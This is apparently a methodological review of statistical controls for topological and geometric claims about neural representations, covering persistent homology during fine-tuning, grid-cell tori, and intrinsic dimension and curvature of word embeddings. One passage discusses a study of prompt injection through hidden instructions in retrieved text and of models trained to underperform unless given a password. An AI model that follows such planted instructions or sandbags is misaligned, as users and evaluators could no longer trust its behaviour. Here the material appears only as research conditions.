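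To test the effect of training, researchers have to compare diagrams from trained and untrained networks. *A roadmap for the computation of persistent homology* notes that comparing data with a null model requires a way to compare the two outputs and a way to judge whether the difference is significant. *Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis* (2013) treats diagrams as random draws and tests the null hypothesis that two groups of them come from the same distribution. With five trained and five untrained networks, for example, researchers would first have to put all the point clouds on the same scale, since lifetimes grow with the size of the activations. They could then compute the average bottleneck distance within the groups and compare it with the value after randomly reassigning the ten diagrams to two groups of five. There are 126 ways to split the diagrams, so the smallest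 possible p-value is about 0.008.

A large language model usually has only one trained network, so researchers could rank the ratio of its most prominent loop among those from at least 19 networks with random weights, the fewest that can give a p-value of 0.05. They would repeat any search over layers in each random network.

The diagram doesn't show whether the network uses the structure either, because it depends only on distances between points. Rotating all of a layer's activations together would leave the diagram unchanged but would probably ruin the network's output, because the later layers' weights fit the original directions.

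## Loops and holes reported in trained networks

Most recent topological claims about neural networks concern how persistence diagrams change during training or differ between two kinds of input, rather than a particular loop in a particular point cloud. Such changes and differences can be real and still have little to do with loops, because every lifetime in a diagram also grows when the cloud expands.

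### Early changes during fine-tuning

Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on replies that people had preferred for being helpful, harmless, or a mixture of both. Early in training, they saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every five steps and ran the same 250 prompts through each checkpoint. The activations at each prompt's last token formed the point cloud. They measured how much the diagram of loops changed between checkpoints using the Wasserstein distance, which pairs up dots as the bottleneck distance does but combines the distances between all the pairs instead of taking only the largest.

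Most of the movement came early in training. As a null model, the researchers shuffled the order of the checkpoints 2,000 times and recomputed the share of movement in the first third of training. The real order gave a significantly larger share in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training goal. The other combination had a p-value of 0.12.

This null tests only the timing of the change. Suppose a cloud of activations only grows, with sizes of 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3 at seven checkpoints. In the real order, all the change in size occurs in the first two steps, while a shuffled order usually spreads it over more steps. A model whose activations grew and then settled would therefore pass the test without any change in topology.

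Malhotra and colleagues also tracked three simpler quantities: the drift of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the mean distance between points. All three showed the same early burst. In Gemma-3-1B, centre drift and variance had reached their lowest level by about step 35, while the diagrams kept changing. The researchers take this as evidence that persistent homology detects something the simpler quantities miss. They may be right, but small random movements of the points could also produce the difference. Such movements largely cancel in an average over 250 points, whereas the Wasserstein distance adds up the resulting shifts of every loop, including loops that are only noise. Applying equally small random displacements to a structureless cloud would show how much the diagrams change from such movements alone.

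Noise alone produces many loops that can shift. An isotropic Gaussian cloud of the same size and dimension had about 238. Its persistence entropy for components, which measures how evenly the total lifetime is divided among them, was about 5.07, close to the values in the fine-tuned models. With 160 points there are 159 finite lifetimes, so the highest possible entropy is ln 159, also about 5.07. In high dimensions nearly all distances are similar, so the lifetimes are nearly equal and the entropy is near its maximum whatever the model has learned.

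### Counting one cloud 64 times

The researchers drew 64 random subsamples of 160 points from each cloud of 250 to see how much the diagrams depended on the choice of prompts. Two such subsamples share about 102 points on average, so treating them as 64 independent observations is pseudoreplication, the error of counting repeated measurements of the same data as new data.

A simple example shows the size of the error. Take two groups of 250 numbers from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 1. Their averages will typically differ by about √(2/250) = 0.089, purely by chance. The averages of subsamples of 160 vary around their own group's average with a standard deviation of only

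√[(1/160)(1 − 160/250)] = 0.047

If someone treats the 64 subsamples in each group as independent, the apparent standard error of the difference is 0.047 × √(2/64) = 0.0084. The chance difference of 0.089 then appears to be more than ten standard errors. About 85% of comparisons between identical groups would be significant at the 5% level, and drawing more subsamples from the same prompts would raise that percentage.

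Malhotra and colleagues found that tests on the subsamples gave p-values far below 0.05 for differences between the training goals. They therefore averaged the 64 subsamples into one observation and repeated the early part of training with three random seeds in three of the models. Shuffling the goals among the nine runs for each model gave p-values of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.998, showing no sign that the goals differed during the early burst. Values so close to 1 probably arise because runs with the same seed resemble each other. Each goal has one run per seed, which makes the goals' averages more alike than those of random groups. Shuffling the goals only within each seed would be a fairer test.

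The paper still concludes that the goals lead to distinguishable diagrams by the end of training. But it has only one full run per goal, so the differences could come from ordinary variation between runs. The paper also cites energy distances (a measure of how much two samples differ) that are "consistently positive", but this measure can't be negative.

### Adversarial inputs and wider clouds

The same problem affects *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, an earlier study from which Malhotra and colleagues took much of their method. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary prompts with prompts whose retrieved text contained a hidden instruction, an attack called prompt injection. For each layer of six language models, they drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 activations from each group and reduced each subsample's diagram to 41 summary numbers. A simple classifier trained on these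 numbers separated the two groups perfectly. They call the attack's effect "topological compression", in which the loops are fewer, form at larger scales and last longer.

Perfect accuracy was easier to reach because the classifier sorted subsamples of 4,096 points rather than individual prompts. Averaging over that many points shrinks random variation 64-fold, so a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, far too small to classify individual prompts, becomes 6.4 standard deviations between subsamples. The subsamples also overlap. The 64 in each group contain 262,144 draws, about four times the number of examples in the whole dataset, so the classifier's training and test data share many prompts. Linear classifiers that sorted single activations, a harder task, still reached 99.5% to 100% accuracy from layer 8 of Mistral 7B onwards.

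The two groups differ, but the difference may be mostly in spread. The most informative summary number was the average scale at which components merge, which was larger for the attacked prompts. This scale is the average length of the links in the shortest network that joins all the points, so it measures how far apart neighbours are.

In the last layer of LLaMA-3 8B, loops in the attacked cloud appeared at scales 18.3 units larger on average and disappeared at scales 18.9 units larger, so their lifetimes grew by only 0.6 units. Enlarging the whole cloud multiplies every scale and lifetime by the same factor. It would produce these figures if the average loop disappeared at 1.03 times the scale at which it appeared, which is plausible for noise loops in high dimensions.

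Enlargement can't explain everything, because it doesn't change the number of loops, and this layer had 192 fewer under attack. But the number of noise loops also depends on how the variance is divided among directions. The prompts may also matter, since the hidden instructions came from several collections of harmful requests and could have made the attacked prompts more varied. Inserting equally varied harmless instructions would test this.

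The pattern has exceptions. In the last layer of Phi-3-mini, the attacked prompts had 136 more loops, and in LLaMA-3 70B the number of loops did not change consistently. For a second attack, the researchers trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. In the underperforming state, loops appeared later at every tested layer of LLaMA-3 8B, but much earlier in the last layer of Mistral 7B.

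A separate analysis in the paper controls for scale better. It plots each neuron's activation in one layer against its activation in the next, after rescaling the activations to zero mean and unit variance. Clean and attacked prompts still differed in the total lifetime of the loops, and this difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the neuron pairings. This is evidence that the way activations carry over between layers changed, but it does not support the claim about the shape of the whole cloud.

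### Overlap between classes

Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, measured how much classes such as cats and dogs overlap in the activations of image classifiers. The method grows balls around the points of both classes and, at each radius, computes the Euler characteristic of the region where the two unions of balls intersect. The Euler characteristic is the number of components minus loops plus voids. Adding up the absolute values over all radii gives a single number for the overlap.

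The null model shuffles the class labels among the pooled points of the two classes. Majhi used 200 images per class, reduced the activations to five principal components without using the labels, and usually drew 199 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value is usually 1/200. The observed overlap divided by its average under shuffling is about 1 if the labels are unrelated to position and approaches 0 as the classes separate. A ring-shaped overlap has one component and one loop, so its Euler characteristic is zero, the same as when the classes do not touch. A further check for this case found no instances in 52,650 measurements.

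A second test compares two checkpoints, layers or networks. It splits the images into eight non-overlapping groups, computes the difference in each, and measures how often randomly flipping the signs of these differences gives an average at least as large as the observed one. There are 2⁸ = 256 sign patterns, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008. These p-values are valid, though much weaker than those from 64 overlapping subsamples.

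An exact test can still mislead if the statistic has units. Majhi first compared checkpoints on the raw overlap, which is measured in the same units as the activations, and 5,633 of the 12,375 comparisons were significant. All 1,125 comparisons for the first epoch (the first pass through the training data) indicated that the classes were becoming more entangled, although the quotients were falling. The activations had spread out so much that even the overlap between randomly labelled groups had grown twentyfold in the deepest stage. When Majhi divided the overlap by the size of the cloud, 2,707 comparisons were significant, and 2,026 of them showed the classes separating.

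Correcting for size alone is not always enough. Across 96 networks, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the size-corrected overlap in 1,743 of 2,160 comparisons in the last stage. But the quotient rose for 32 of 45 class pairs, because the overlap between randomly labelled groups also shrank. Weight decay simplified the whole cloud without separating the classes further. Augmentation (training on randomly shifted and mirrored images) separated them, lowering the quotient for 44 of the 45 pairs.

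These results concern separation more than holes. The overlaps in these networks were separate blobs. A simple count of each point's nearest neighbours from the other class ranked pairs of handwritten digits by confusability about as well as the topological quotient did.

### One triple against the largest of three pairs

The topological method can also measure the overlap of three classes at once. Majhi compared each triple's quotient with the largest quotient among its three pairs. In trained networks, the triple's quotient was no larger in 97% of cases, and in 99.5% of cases in the deep layers. This suggests that networks entangle classes mostly in pairs.

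However, the comparison is biased towards that result. If the four quotients were independent draws from the same distribution, each would be the largest a quarter of the time, so a triple's quotient would be smaller than the largest of its three pairs' quotients 75% of the time by chance. In two kinds of data with no class structure, Majhi measured a rate of 83% (66 of 80 triples). The percentage is therefore weak evidence, and the size of the ratio between the two quotients is more informative.

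| Data | Triples no larger than their largest pair | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian clouds | 33 of 40 | 0.93 |
| Untrained networks, shuffled labels | 33 of 40 | 0.97 |
| Raw pixels | 119 of 120 | 0.73 |
| Three untrained networks, last layer | 120 of 120 in each | 0.76 to 0.78 |
| Networks trained on true labels, deep layers | 597 of 600 | 0.47 |
| Network trained on random labels, last stage | 120 of 120 | 0.34 |

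The pattern is therefore genuine in that it exceeds noise, but it came from the pixels rather than from training. Networks with random weights passed it on almost unchanged, and training on true labels strengthened it.

The network in the last row memorized random labels with 99.99% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. In its early layers, the random classes were as mixed as shuffled ones, with average quotients of 0.99 to 1.02. In the last stage, the quotient fell to 0.26, all 45 pairs separated, and the pattern for triples was stronger than in networks trained on real categories. Memorizing meaningless categories can therefore produce this pattern, so the pattern alone does not show that a network has learned how its categories relate.

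The pattern is geometrically likely because the region where three classes overlap lies inside each pair's overlap. It is not inevitable, as Majhi showed by constructing Gaussian clouds in which the triple's quotient was almost twice the largest pair's.

### A loop that the task predicts

For some tasks, researchers can predict which loop a network should learn. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime. With a prime of 197, for example, 196 + 3 gives 2. The numbers form a cycle, because repeatedly adding one passes through all 197 of them and returns to the start. Earlier work had also found circular encodings in transformers trained on this task. By contrast, Fay and colleagues had no predicted loop and did not try to interpret the ones they found.

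These networks show grokking, meaning they memorize the training examples first and generalize to new ones only much later. The point cloud consisted of the 197 learned vectors for the numbers, centred and normalized. The longest lifetime of any loop stayed at about 0.08 while a transformer was only memorizing, then rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 when the transformer began to generalize. The results held for three primes and for a simpler network without attention.

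The best control is the timing of the loop's appearance. Transformers trained on 30% of all sums generalized after 15,000 to 20,000 steps, and those trained on 20% after 35,000 to 45,000. The loop appeared correspondingly later in the second group, so it wasn't just a product of how long training had run. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with no natural cycle, loops grew gradually and none stood out.

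Tang and colleagues also shuffled some of the training labels. With up to 10% shuffled, the transformer still generalized, and its longest lifetime correlated with test accuracy across checkpoints. With 20% or more shuffled, it failed to generalize within 60,000 steps, and the correlation practically disappeared. The loss of correlation is weak evidence, because accuracy that hardly changes can't correlate strongly with anything. The loop itself also weakened as more labels were shuffled, which is more convincing evidence.

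A loss of dimensions could still account for part of the longer lifetimes. During grokking, the estimated intrinsic dimension of the transformer's second-layer activations fell from 20–25 to about 5. In a Gaussian cloud, the standard deviation of the distances between points is about 16% of their average in 20 dimensions and 32% in 5. When distances vary more, even loops that arise from noise can last longer relative to the cloud's size. If the number vectors lost dimensions in the same way, their longest lifetime would have risen even if they formed no ring. Measuring the longest lifetime in a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance would show how large this effect is.

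Fourier analysis provides evidence that the loop is a true circle. The variance of the number vectors became concentrated in a few frequencies, as it would if the numbers were arranged around circles. Accuracy computed from only those frequencies also followed the network's test accuracy, which suggests that the network uses them. But the loop's growth can't explain the transformer's first improvements, because accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the diagram did. In the simpler network, the two changed at about the same time.

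Majhi also studied grokking on addition modulo 97 and found that changes in the scale of the activations can easily imitate the effect. Changes in the raw overlap between classes had a correlation of −0.80 with changes in accuracy on held-out sums, but most of this correlation came from weight decay shrinking the activations. When the overlap was corrected for size, the correlation was −0.33, which Majhi does not consider a finding.

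### The torus in rat grid cells

Neuroscience offers an example with a more specific prediction. Each grid cell in a rat's brain fires at locations that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Cells in one group, called a module, share the same pattern but shift it by different amounts, so the module's activity encodes the animal's position within one repeating tile. An animal that leaves the tile on one side enters it again on the opposite side. Joining the opposite edges gives a torus, which is the predicted shape of the module's activity. The simulation study *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* recovered this torus from artificial grid cells before anyone had recorded enough real ones, and found that success depended on the number of cells.

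A torus has one component, two independent loops and one void. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded six modules in three rats, with between 65 and 149 cells per module in the main analysis. They reduced the activity to six principal components and computed the persistence diagrams. For the null model, they shuffled the data 1,000 times by rotating each cell's spike times by a random amount, which keeps the number of spikes but breaks the coordination between cells. While the rats explored an open arena, all six modules showed the four features predicted for a torus, each with a longer lifetime than any in the shuffled data. This gives a p-value of 1/1,001, just under 0.001. Comparing each feature with the longest lifetime in the shuffled data also accounts for the many features in a diagram.

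The torus found while the rat explores partly follows from the hexagonal firing pattern. Sleep is a harder test because the animal isn't moving through the room. The torus persisted in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. Individual cells also kept roughly the same positions on it. Between the arena and REM sleep, a cell's preferred position moved by 31.5 degrees on average, compared with about 136 degrees when the researchers shuffled the cells.

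Gardner and colleagues did not detect the torus in one module during sleep. They suggest this may be because the module had only 72 cells, but they did detect it in another module with 65. In the module where they did not detect the torus only in slow-wave sleep, it appeared when they analysed just the 69 cells that fire in bursts. They had defined that class by firing patterns in the arena, not by topology, which makes the result more credible, although it took a further search to find.

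Later work supports the torus but complicates its explanation. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* found it in head-fixed mice running on a wheel, so a two-dimensional structure appeared during one-dimensional movement. di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, report that rhythmic brain activity plays a key part in producing the torus. Randomly rotating the spike times also breaks any rhythm the cells share, so that null can't separate the rhythm's contribution from that of the animal's position.

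### Controls for size and spread

A point cloud can change in overall size, in how its variance is spread across directions, or in its holes. The designs differ in which of the first two changes, size or variance spread, they rule out as an explanation.

| Design | Example | Rules out size? | Rules out a change in covariance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled checkpoint order | Malhotra and colleagues | No | No |
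| Difference between groups, activations not rescaled | Fay and colleagues, whole clouds | No | No |
| Clouds rescaled before the comparison | Tang and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Labels shuffled within one cloud | Majhi | Yes | No: classes with different means or spreads also pass |
| Predicted number of loops and voids | Gardner and colleagues | Yes | Largely |
| Covariance-matched Gaussian | None of the four network studies | Yes | Yes |

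The spike-time shuffle can't establish on its own that grid-cell activity forms a torus. Shuffling destroys the covariance between cells, so some other kind of coordination might also pass the test. The torus prediction helps rule this out, because a change in covariance has no particular tendency to produce exactly two long-lived loops and one void. Claims that loops are merely fewer, larger or later are less specific, so a change in covariance could more easily explain them, and the obvious test is a covariance-matched null. Researchers could fit one Gaussian to the clean activations and another to the attacked ones, draw equally many points from each, and check whether the loops differ as much between the two Gaussian samples as between the real clouds.

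## Dimension and curvature of word embeddings

Those studies lack a covariance-matched comparison, but Quigley made one for word embeddings. Researchers have described these embeddings as low-dimensional, as curved and as tree-like, with general words near a trunk and specific ones on the branches. Each description rests on a number calculated from the distances between vectors. Quigley calculated these numbers for GloVe and Word2Vec, and for Gaussian noise with the same covariance. The noise was about as tree-like as the word vectors.

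### Estimating dimension from neighbours

A disc with twice the radius has four times the area, and a ball with twice the radius has eight times the volume. In m dimensions the factor is 2^m, so the rate at which a growing ball takes in points reveals the dimension. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, turned this into one of the most widely used estimators. For a point x, let T_j be the distance to its j-th nearest neighbour, and choose a number of neighbours k. The estimate at x is

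m̂(x) = 1 / [average of ln(T_k / T_j) over j = 1, …, k − 1]

If the points lie evenly around x, the ball of radius T_j fills a fraction (T_j/T_k)^m of the ball of radius T_k, and these fractions behave like random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm of such a number averages 1, so ln(T_k/T_j) averages 1/m.

Suppose k = 4 and the neighbours are at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The three logarithms are 0.69, 0.36 and 0.11, their average is 0.385, and the estimate is 2.6. If the distances are 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 1, the average is 0.059 and the estimate is 17. Nearly equal distances therefore produce a high estimate of dimension.

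A single estimate is very noisy, with a standard deviation of about m/√(k − 3), where m is the dimension. That equals m when k = 4 and is about a quarter of m when k = 20. Averaging over all the points removes most of this noise, but the type of average matters. The ordinary mean of 2.6 and 17 is 9.8, while the harmonic mean, which averages the logarithms before inverting, is 4.5. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) reports that the harmonic mean is much better when k is small.

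Averaging doesn't remove bias. In Levina and Bickel's simulations, the estimates were too high for very small k and too low for large k, and the underestimation grew with the true dimension. A ball has to be small for the points in it to be spread evenly, but in high dimensions a small ball contains enough points only if the sample is enormous. The underestimation matters a great deal for word embeddings, since the estimator returned 61 to 71 when given 2,000 noise points that fill all 300 dimensions of the space. Levina and Bickel expected it to matter little in practice because they thought interesting data would have a low dimension.

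No single correction works for every shape either. The survey found that estimators often overestimate the dimension of sets of rotation matrices, so a correction fitted to spheres and cubes would make those estimates worse.

### Curvature and tree-likeness

On a sphere, small discs around two nearby points are slightly closer together on average than their centres are. On a plane they are exactly as far apart as their centres, and on a saddle further. Ollivier, in *Ricci curvature of Markov chains on metric spaces*, extended this comparison to spaces that need not be smooth:

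κ(x, y) = 1 − W(m_x, m_y) / d(x, y)

Here m_x is a unit of mass placed around x, d is the distance between the two points, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work (mass times distance moved) needed to rearrange the mass around one point to match the mass around the other. Quigley puts half of the mass on the word itself and divides the rest equally among its 15 nearest neighbours.

If two words are among each other's 15 neighbours and share the other 14, only 7/15 of the mass has to move, so κ is 8/15, or 0.53. If they share none of the 14, and the mass on each has to travel as far as the distance between the two words, κ is only 0.07. This version of curvature therefore depends largely on how much neighbourhoods overlap. *Ollivier curvature of random geometric graphs converges to Ricci curvature* (2020) links it mathematically to the curvature of an underlying smooth surface, but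 the link holds in the limit of ever denser points, and 2,000 words in 300 dimensions are far from that limit. Quigley therefore interprets a high κ as overlap and makes no claim about the curvature of a surface.

Gromov hyperbolicity measures how tree-like a set of distances is. There are three ways to split four points into two pairs. Each way gives a sum of the distances within the two pairs, and δ is half the difference between the largest sum and the second largest. In a tree those two sums are always equal, so δ is zero. For the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, so δ is 0.41, or 0.29 of the diameter.

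Khrulkov and colleagues proposed that data suit hyperbolic space if the ratio of the largest δ found to the diameter is low. Volume in hyperbolic space grows exponentially with distance, as the number of twigs on a tree does. But random points in high dimensions are all about equally far apart, which makes the three sums nearly equal and δ small even when the data have no tree structure.

### Building the matched nulls

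Quigley's remedy is to run each statistic T on the embedding and on ten draws from a null model, and report

σ = (T of the embedding − mean of T over the null draws) / standard deviation of T over the null draws

Any bias that affects both equally cancels in the subtraction.

To build the covariance-matched null, calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the word vectors, and find a triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ = Σ. Then draw 300 independent standard normal numbers, collect them in a vector ε, and compute

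z = μ + Lε

The numbers in ε form a round cloud, which L stretches and tilts to match the real cloud's covariance. The result has the same principal components as the original, with the same variance along each, but none of its clusters, curves or branches. A Gaussian is the natural choice because it has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and so adds the least structure beyond them.

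The coordinate-permuted null, which shuffles each of the 300 columns separately, keeps outliers that a Gaussian would lack but loses the covariance. If a statistic differs only from the covariance-matched Gaussian null, the values in the individual coordinates are enough to explain it. If it differs only from the permuted null, the covariance is enough. For example, the best-connected word in Word2Vec's neighbour graph had 113 links, which was 8.5 standard deviations above the permuted null but only 2.6 above the Gaussian one, so the covariance can account for most of the excess.

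People usually compare word vectors by angle, so the main analysis scales every vector to length one, including the null draws. This scaling slightly changes the covariance the null was meant to match. Quigley checks whether the null still matches the data using the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The ratio is 300 if the variance is equal in all 300 directions and 1 if it lies in a single one. GloVe passes this check, but Word2Vec fails it by 13 standard deviations. The Word2Vec mismatch should make the real effects look smaller, because the null spreads its variance over fewer directions than the data does.

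### Low dimension without a tree

| Statistic | Embedding | Value | Null mean | Difference in null standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension, k = 20 | GloVe | 25.9 | 60.6 | −118 |
| Dimension, k = 20 | Word2Vec | 27.2 | 71.3 | −125 |
| Mean curvature κ | GloVe | 0.167 | 0.075 | +45 |
| Mean curvature κ | Word2Vec | 0.134 | 0.052 | +146 |
| δ / diameter | GloVe | 0.095 | 0.107 | −1.3 |
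| δ / diameter | Word2Vec | 0.086 | 0.100 | −2.0 |

The estimated dimension of the word embeddings is 26, far below that of the covariance-matched null and almost as far below that of the permuted null. Only this gap is informative, because the estimates themselves are far too low. The null fills 300 dimensions, yet its estimated dimension is only 61 to 71, so an estimate of 26 does not show that words lie on a 26-dimensional surface.

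The gap could arise even if the words don't lie on a single surface. In GloVe the local estimates have a standard deviation of 12.8, about twice what the noise formula gives for a uniform dimension of 26, so the dimension probably differs from word to word. Tight clusters could also lower the average. Quigley looked for dense clusters among 20,000 words and found mostly lists that recur in the training text. Word2Vec had clusters of news boilerplate, first names, cities from datelines, and basketball and hockey players, but none of colours, animals or kinship terms. Removing the clusters changed the dimension by at most 0.6, and left 73% of the curvature excess in GloVe and 91% in Word2Vec. A finer mixture of clusters could still be responsible.

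The neighbour graph confirms that neighbourhoods overlap more than the covariance implies. The average link belongs to 7.3 triangles in GloVe, compared with 2.4 in the null, and to 4.7 in Word2Vec, compared with 1.05 in the null. Quigley warns that low dimension and high overlap may be the same property measured twice, since both depend on small sets of neighbours and vary together even in structureless data.

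The evidence for a tree is much weaker. Both ratios are within two standard deviations of the null. A lower ratio is usually read as more tree-like, but uniformly random directions gave a lower ratio than GloVe did. In the samples of individual words, all the differences from the covariance-matched null were negative, so a small effect may exist, but detecting it would take a pooled test over many separate samples.

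GloVe looks tree-like if its vectors keep their original lengths. The ratio is then 0.047 against 0.097, a difference of 5.3 standard deviations, and the neighbour graph has a few hubs, words that are close neighbours of a great many others. These hubs make the graph star-shaped, and a star has a low δ for the same reason a tree does. Checking whether the hubs have anything to do with meaning requires going back to the training text.

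### Retraining on shuffled text

A null derived from the finished word vectors cannot separate the effect of the text from the effect of the training method. Quigley therefore trained new embeddings on the first 500 million tokens of English Wikipedia and on three copies with the tokens shuffled within blocks of 100 million. Shuffling preserves little besides word frequencies. Quigley trained two models on each text, one with GloVe's method and one with skip-gram, which learns to predict the words near a given word. Each model had its own covariance-matched null.

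| Model | Text | Dimension | Null | Curvature κ | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | Intact | 27.2 | 61.0 | 0.158 | 0.057 |
| Skip-gram | Shuffled | 71.1 | 75.6 | 0.175 | 0.082 |
| GloVe | Intact | 32.1 | 53.7 | 0.105 | 0.063 |
| GloVe | Shuffled | 42.2 | 38.2 | 0.118 | 0.156 |

For skip-gram, the local dimension is 33.8 below the null on intact text and 4.6 below it on shuffled text, so shuffling leaves 13% of the deficit. For GloVe, it leaves none. This is good evidence that the low local dimension comes mainly from word co-occurrence statistics, which also produce the circle of months.

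That conclusion holds only for estimators based on close neighbours. The correlation dimension, which measures how fast the number of pairs within a given distance grows, uses much larger distances. By that measure, the shuffled models had an even larger deficit than the originals. For skip-gram, the deficit was 9.4 after shuffling and 7.3 before. Word frequency alone can concentrate the vectors around one direction or along a curve, and an estimator that uses large enough distances will then give a low dimension.

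Curvature is harder to interpret. Skip-gram trained on shuffled text reproduced 91% of the original model's excess curvature, but its graph was different. Its best-connected word had about 900 links, compared with 74 in the original. When two words share the same few hubs as neighbours, their neighbourhoods overlap and κ is high. In the original, the overlap was spread across the whole cloud. A similar excess can therefore have two causes, and we can't tell from its size alone which one applies to the original model.

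GloVe's curvature excess disappeared after shuffling, but this is weak evidence that the excess came from the text. The shuffled model's κ was actually higher than the original's, and fell below its null only because that null was higher still. With meaningless contexts, GloVe's vectors collapsed to a participation ratio of 11, and a Gaussian with so few effective dimensions has overlapping neighbourhoods anyway. Because the two models' nulls differ so much, comparing their excesses is unreliable, and Quigley treats the attribution only as a bound.

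With unscaled vectors, shuffled text reproduced all of the tree-like ratio's difference from the null (122% for skip-gram and 110% for GloVe). Word frequency and vector length are therefore enough to produce a ratio that others might present as evidence of a hierarchy of meanings.

These results come from one corpus, one model per method on the intact text, and three shuffles. The conclusions extend to the released versions of GloVe and Word2Vec only because the Wikipedia models resemble them. The threshold for a finding, three null standard deviations, is a convention, and it doesn't account for how much an embedding's own score varies between samples of words. Quigley could estimate that variation only from one repeated sample. The estimate is about twice the spread of the ten null draws, with a 95% range from 0.95 to 68 times that spread. At the top of that range, even Word2Vec's 146 standard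 deviations would not meet the threshold. The raw figures are more reassuring, because a change in dimension of at most 0.6 between samples can't plausibly explain a gap of 35 or 44.

### Too few points

The dimension of a small cluster of words will look low even if the cluster is a random sample. On a structureless Gaussian cloud with a covariance similar to GloVe's, the estimated dimension was 63.8 with 2,000 points, 54.8 with 500, 49.1 with 250 and 31.7 with 50. The estimated curvature rose from 0.067 to 0.231 as the number of points fell from 2,000 to 50. With fewer points, each point's 20 nearest neighbours are further away, so the ball containing them is no longer small.

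Fitting a null to the cluster itself causes another problem, related to the one that inflates similarity scores for wide networks. Fifty points have variance in at most 49 directions, so their covariance matrix is rank-deficient, and every Gaussian point drawn from it lies in the same 49-dimensional subspace. Such a null is thinner than the distribution the words came from, has too low a dimension and can hide a real deficit. (In one passage Quigley gives this bias the opposite sign, but elsewhere treats a null that is too thin as hiding a deficit, which is what the geometry implies.)

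The standard repair is Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with that of a perfectly round cloud:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)Σ + α · (average variance) · I

where I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. The mixture has variance in every direction, but it is rounder than the data, so it errs the other way. On structureless clouds of 50 to 200 points with unequal variances, shrinkage alone produced dimension deficits of 2.9 to 4.6 standard deviations and curvature excesses of 2.4 to 5.1. Much of that range is over the threshold for a discovery.

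Comparing clusters with random subsets of the same size avoids both problems. Three dense Word2Vec clusters of 186 to 502 words still had a lower dimension, with a median of 17.0 compared with 32.2 for the random subsets.

### Dimension from layer to layer

Many researchers have applied the same family of estimators to activations and found that the dimension rises in a network's early layers and falls in later ones. Some interpret the rise as the emergence of abstraction. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that a rise is mathematically impossible. Almost every layer is a Lipschitz map, meaning that it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor. Such a map can lower the dimension of a set of points but can't expand a curve into a surface. For language models, the exact dimension is zero, because a finite number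 of token sequences gives a finite set of points.

The theorem concerns infinitely small distances, whereas estimators use the distances between nearest neighbours. A layer could wind a curve so tightly that it appears to fill a surface at any scale the sample can resolve, and a dimension estimate of two would then be a fair description. So the estimates may well be informative, though not about dimension in the strict sense.

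Schulte and Rügamer suggest what that information is. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the distances to the first and the 64th neighbour grew by similar amounts, so their ratio moved towards one and the dimension estimate rose. The estimates also rose and fell with the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which is high when the variance is spread over many directions. If the covariance drives the pattern, a matched Gaussian at each layer should show it too, which would be simple to test.

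### The manifold as the null hypothesis

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the token embeddings of four language models. These embeddings are the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. The null hypothesis was that tokens lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with the same number of dimensions everywhere. Rejecting it is evidence against that structure, whereas rejecting Quigley's null model, which has no structure beyond its covariance, is evidence of further structure.

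The manifold hypothesis is testable only with a limit on curvature, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it can bend sharply enough. The test uses the reach as this limit, which is roughly the distance within which the surface neither bends back on itself nor comes close to another part of itself. For each token, the test counts the other tokens within radius r and plots the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. If the tokens lie on a manifold, the plot is a straight line for r below the reach, and its slope is the manifold's dimension. The test rejects the hypothesis at a token if the slope changes significantly (p < 0.001).

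A looser null hypothesis, the fiber bundle, allows the slope to fall as r grows. For example, a narrow ribbon looks two-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away, so its slope falls. Only a rise in the slope is evidence against a fiber bundle.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | 0.1% of tokens | Fiber bundle rejected (small or large radius) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 19 |
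| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 1 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 3 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 0 |

Robinson and colleagues describe the rejections as frequent and say that their p-values account for multiple testing. But the total of 195 rejections is suspiciously close to the about 165 false alarms that uncorrected tests would give at this threshold. If the listed p-values are uncorrected, multiplying each by the number of tokens in its model leaves seven tokens below 0.05, with at least one in every model. The claim that none of the four embeddings is a smooth manifold with the assumed reach would still hold, but most of the tokens on the list would no longer be significant. The fiber bundle hypothesis would still be rejected only in GPT2.

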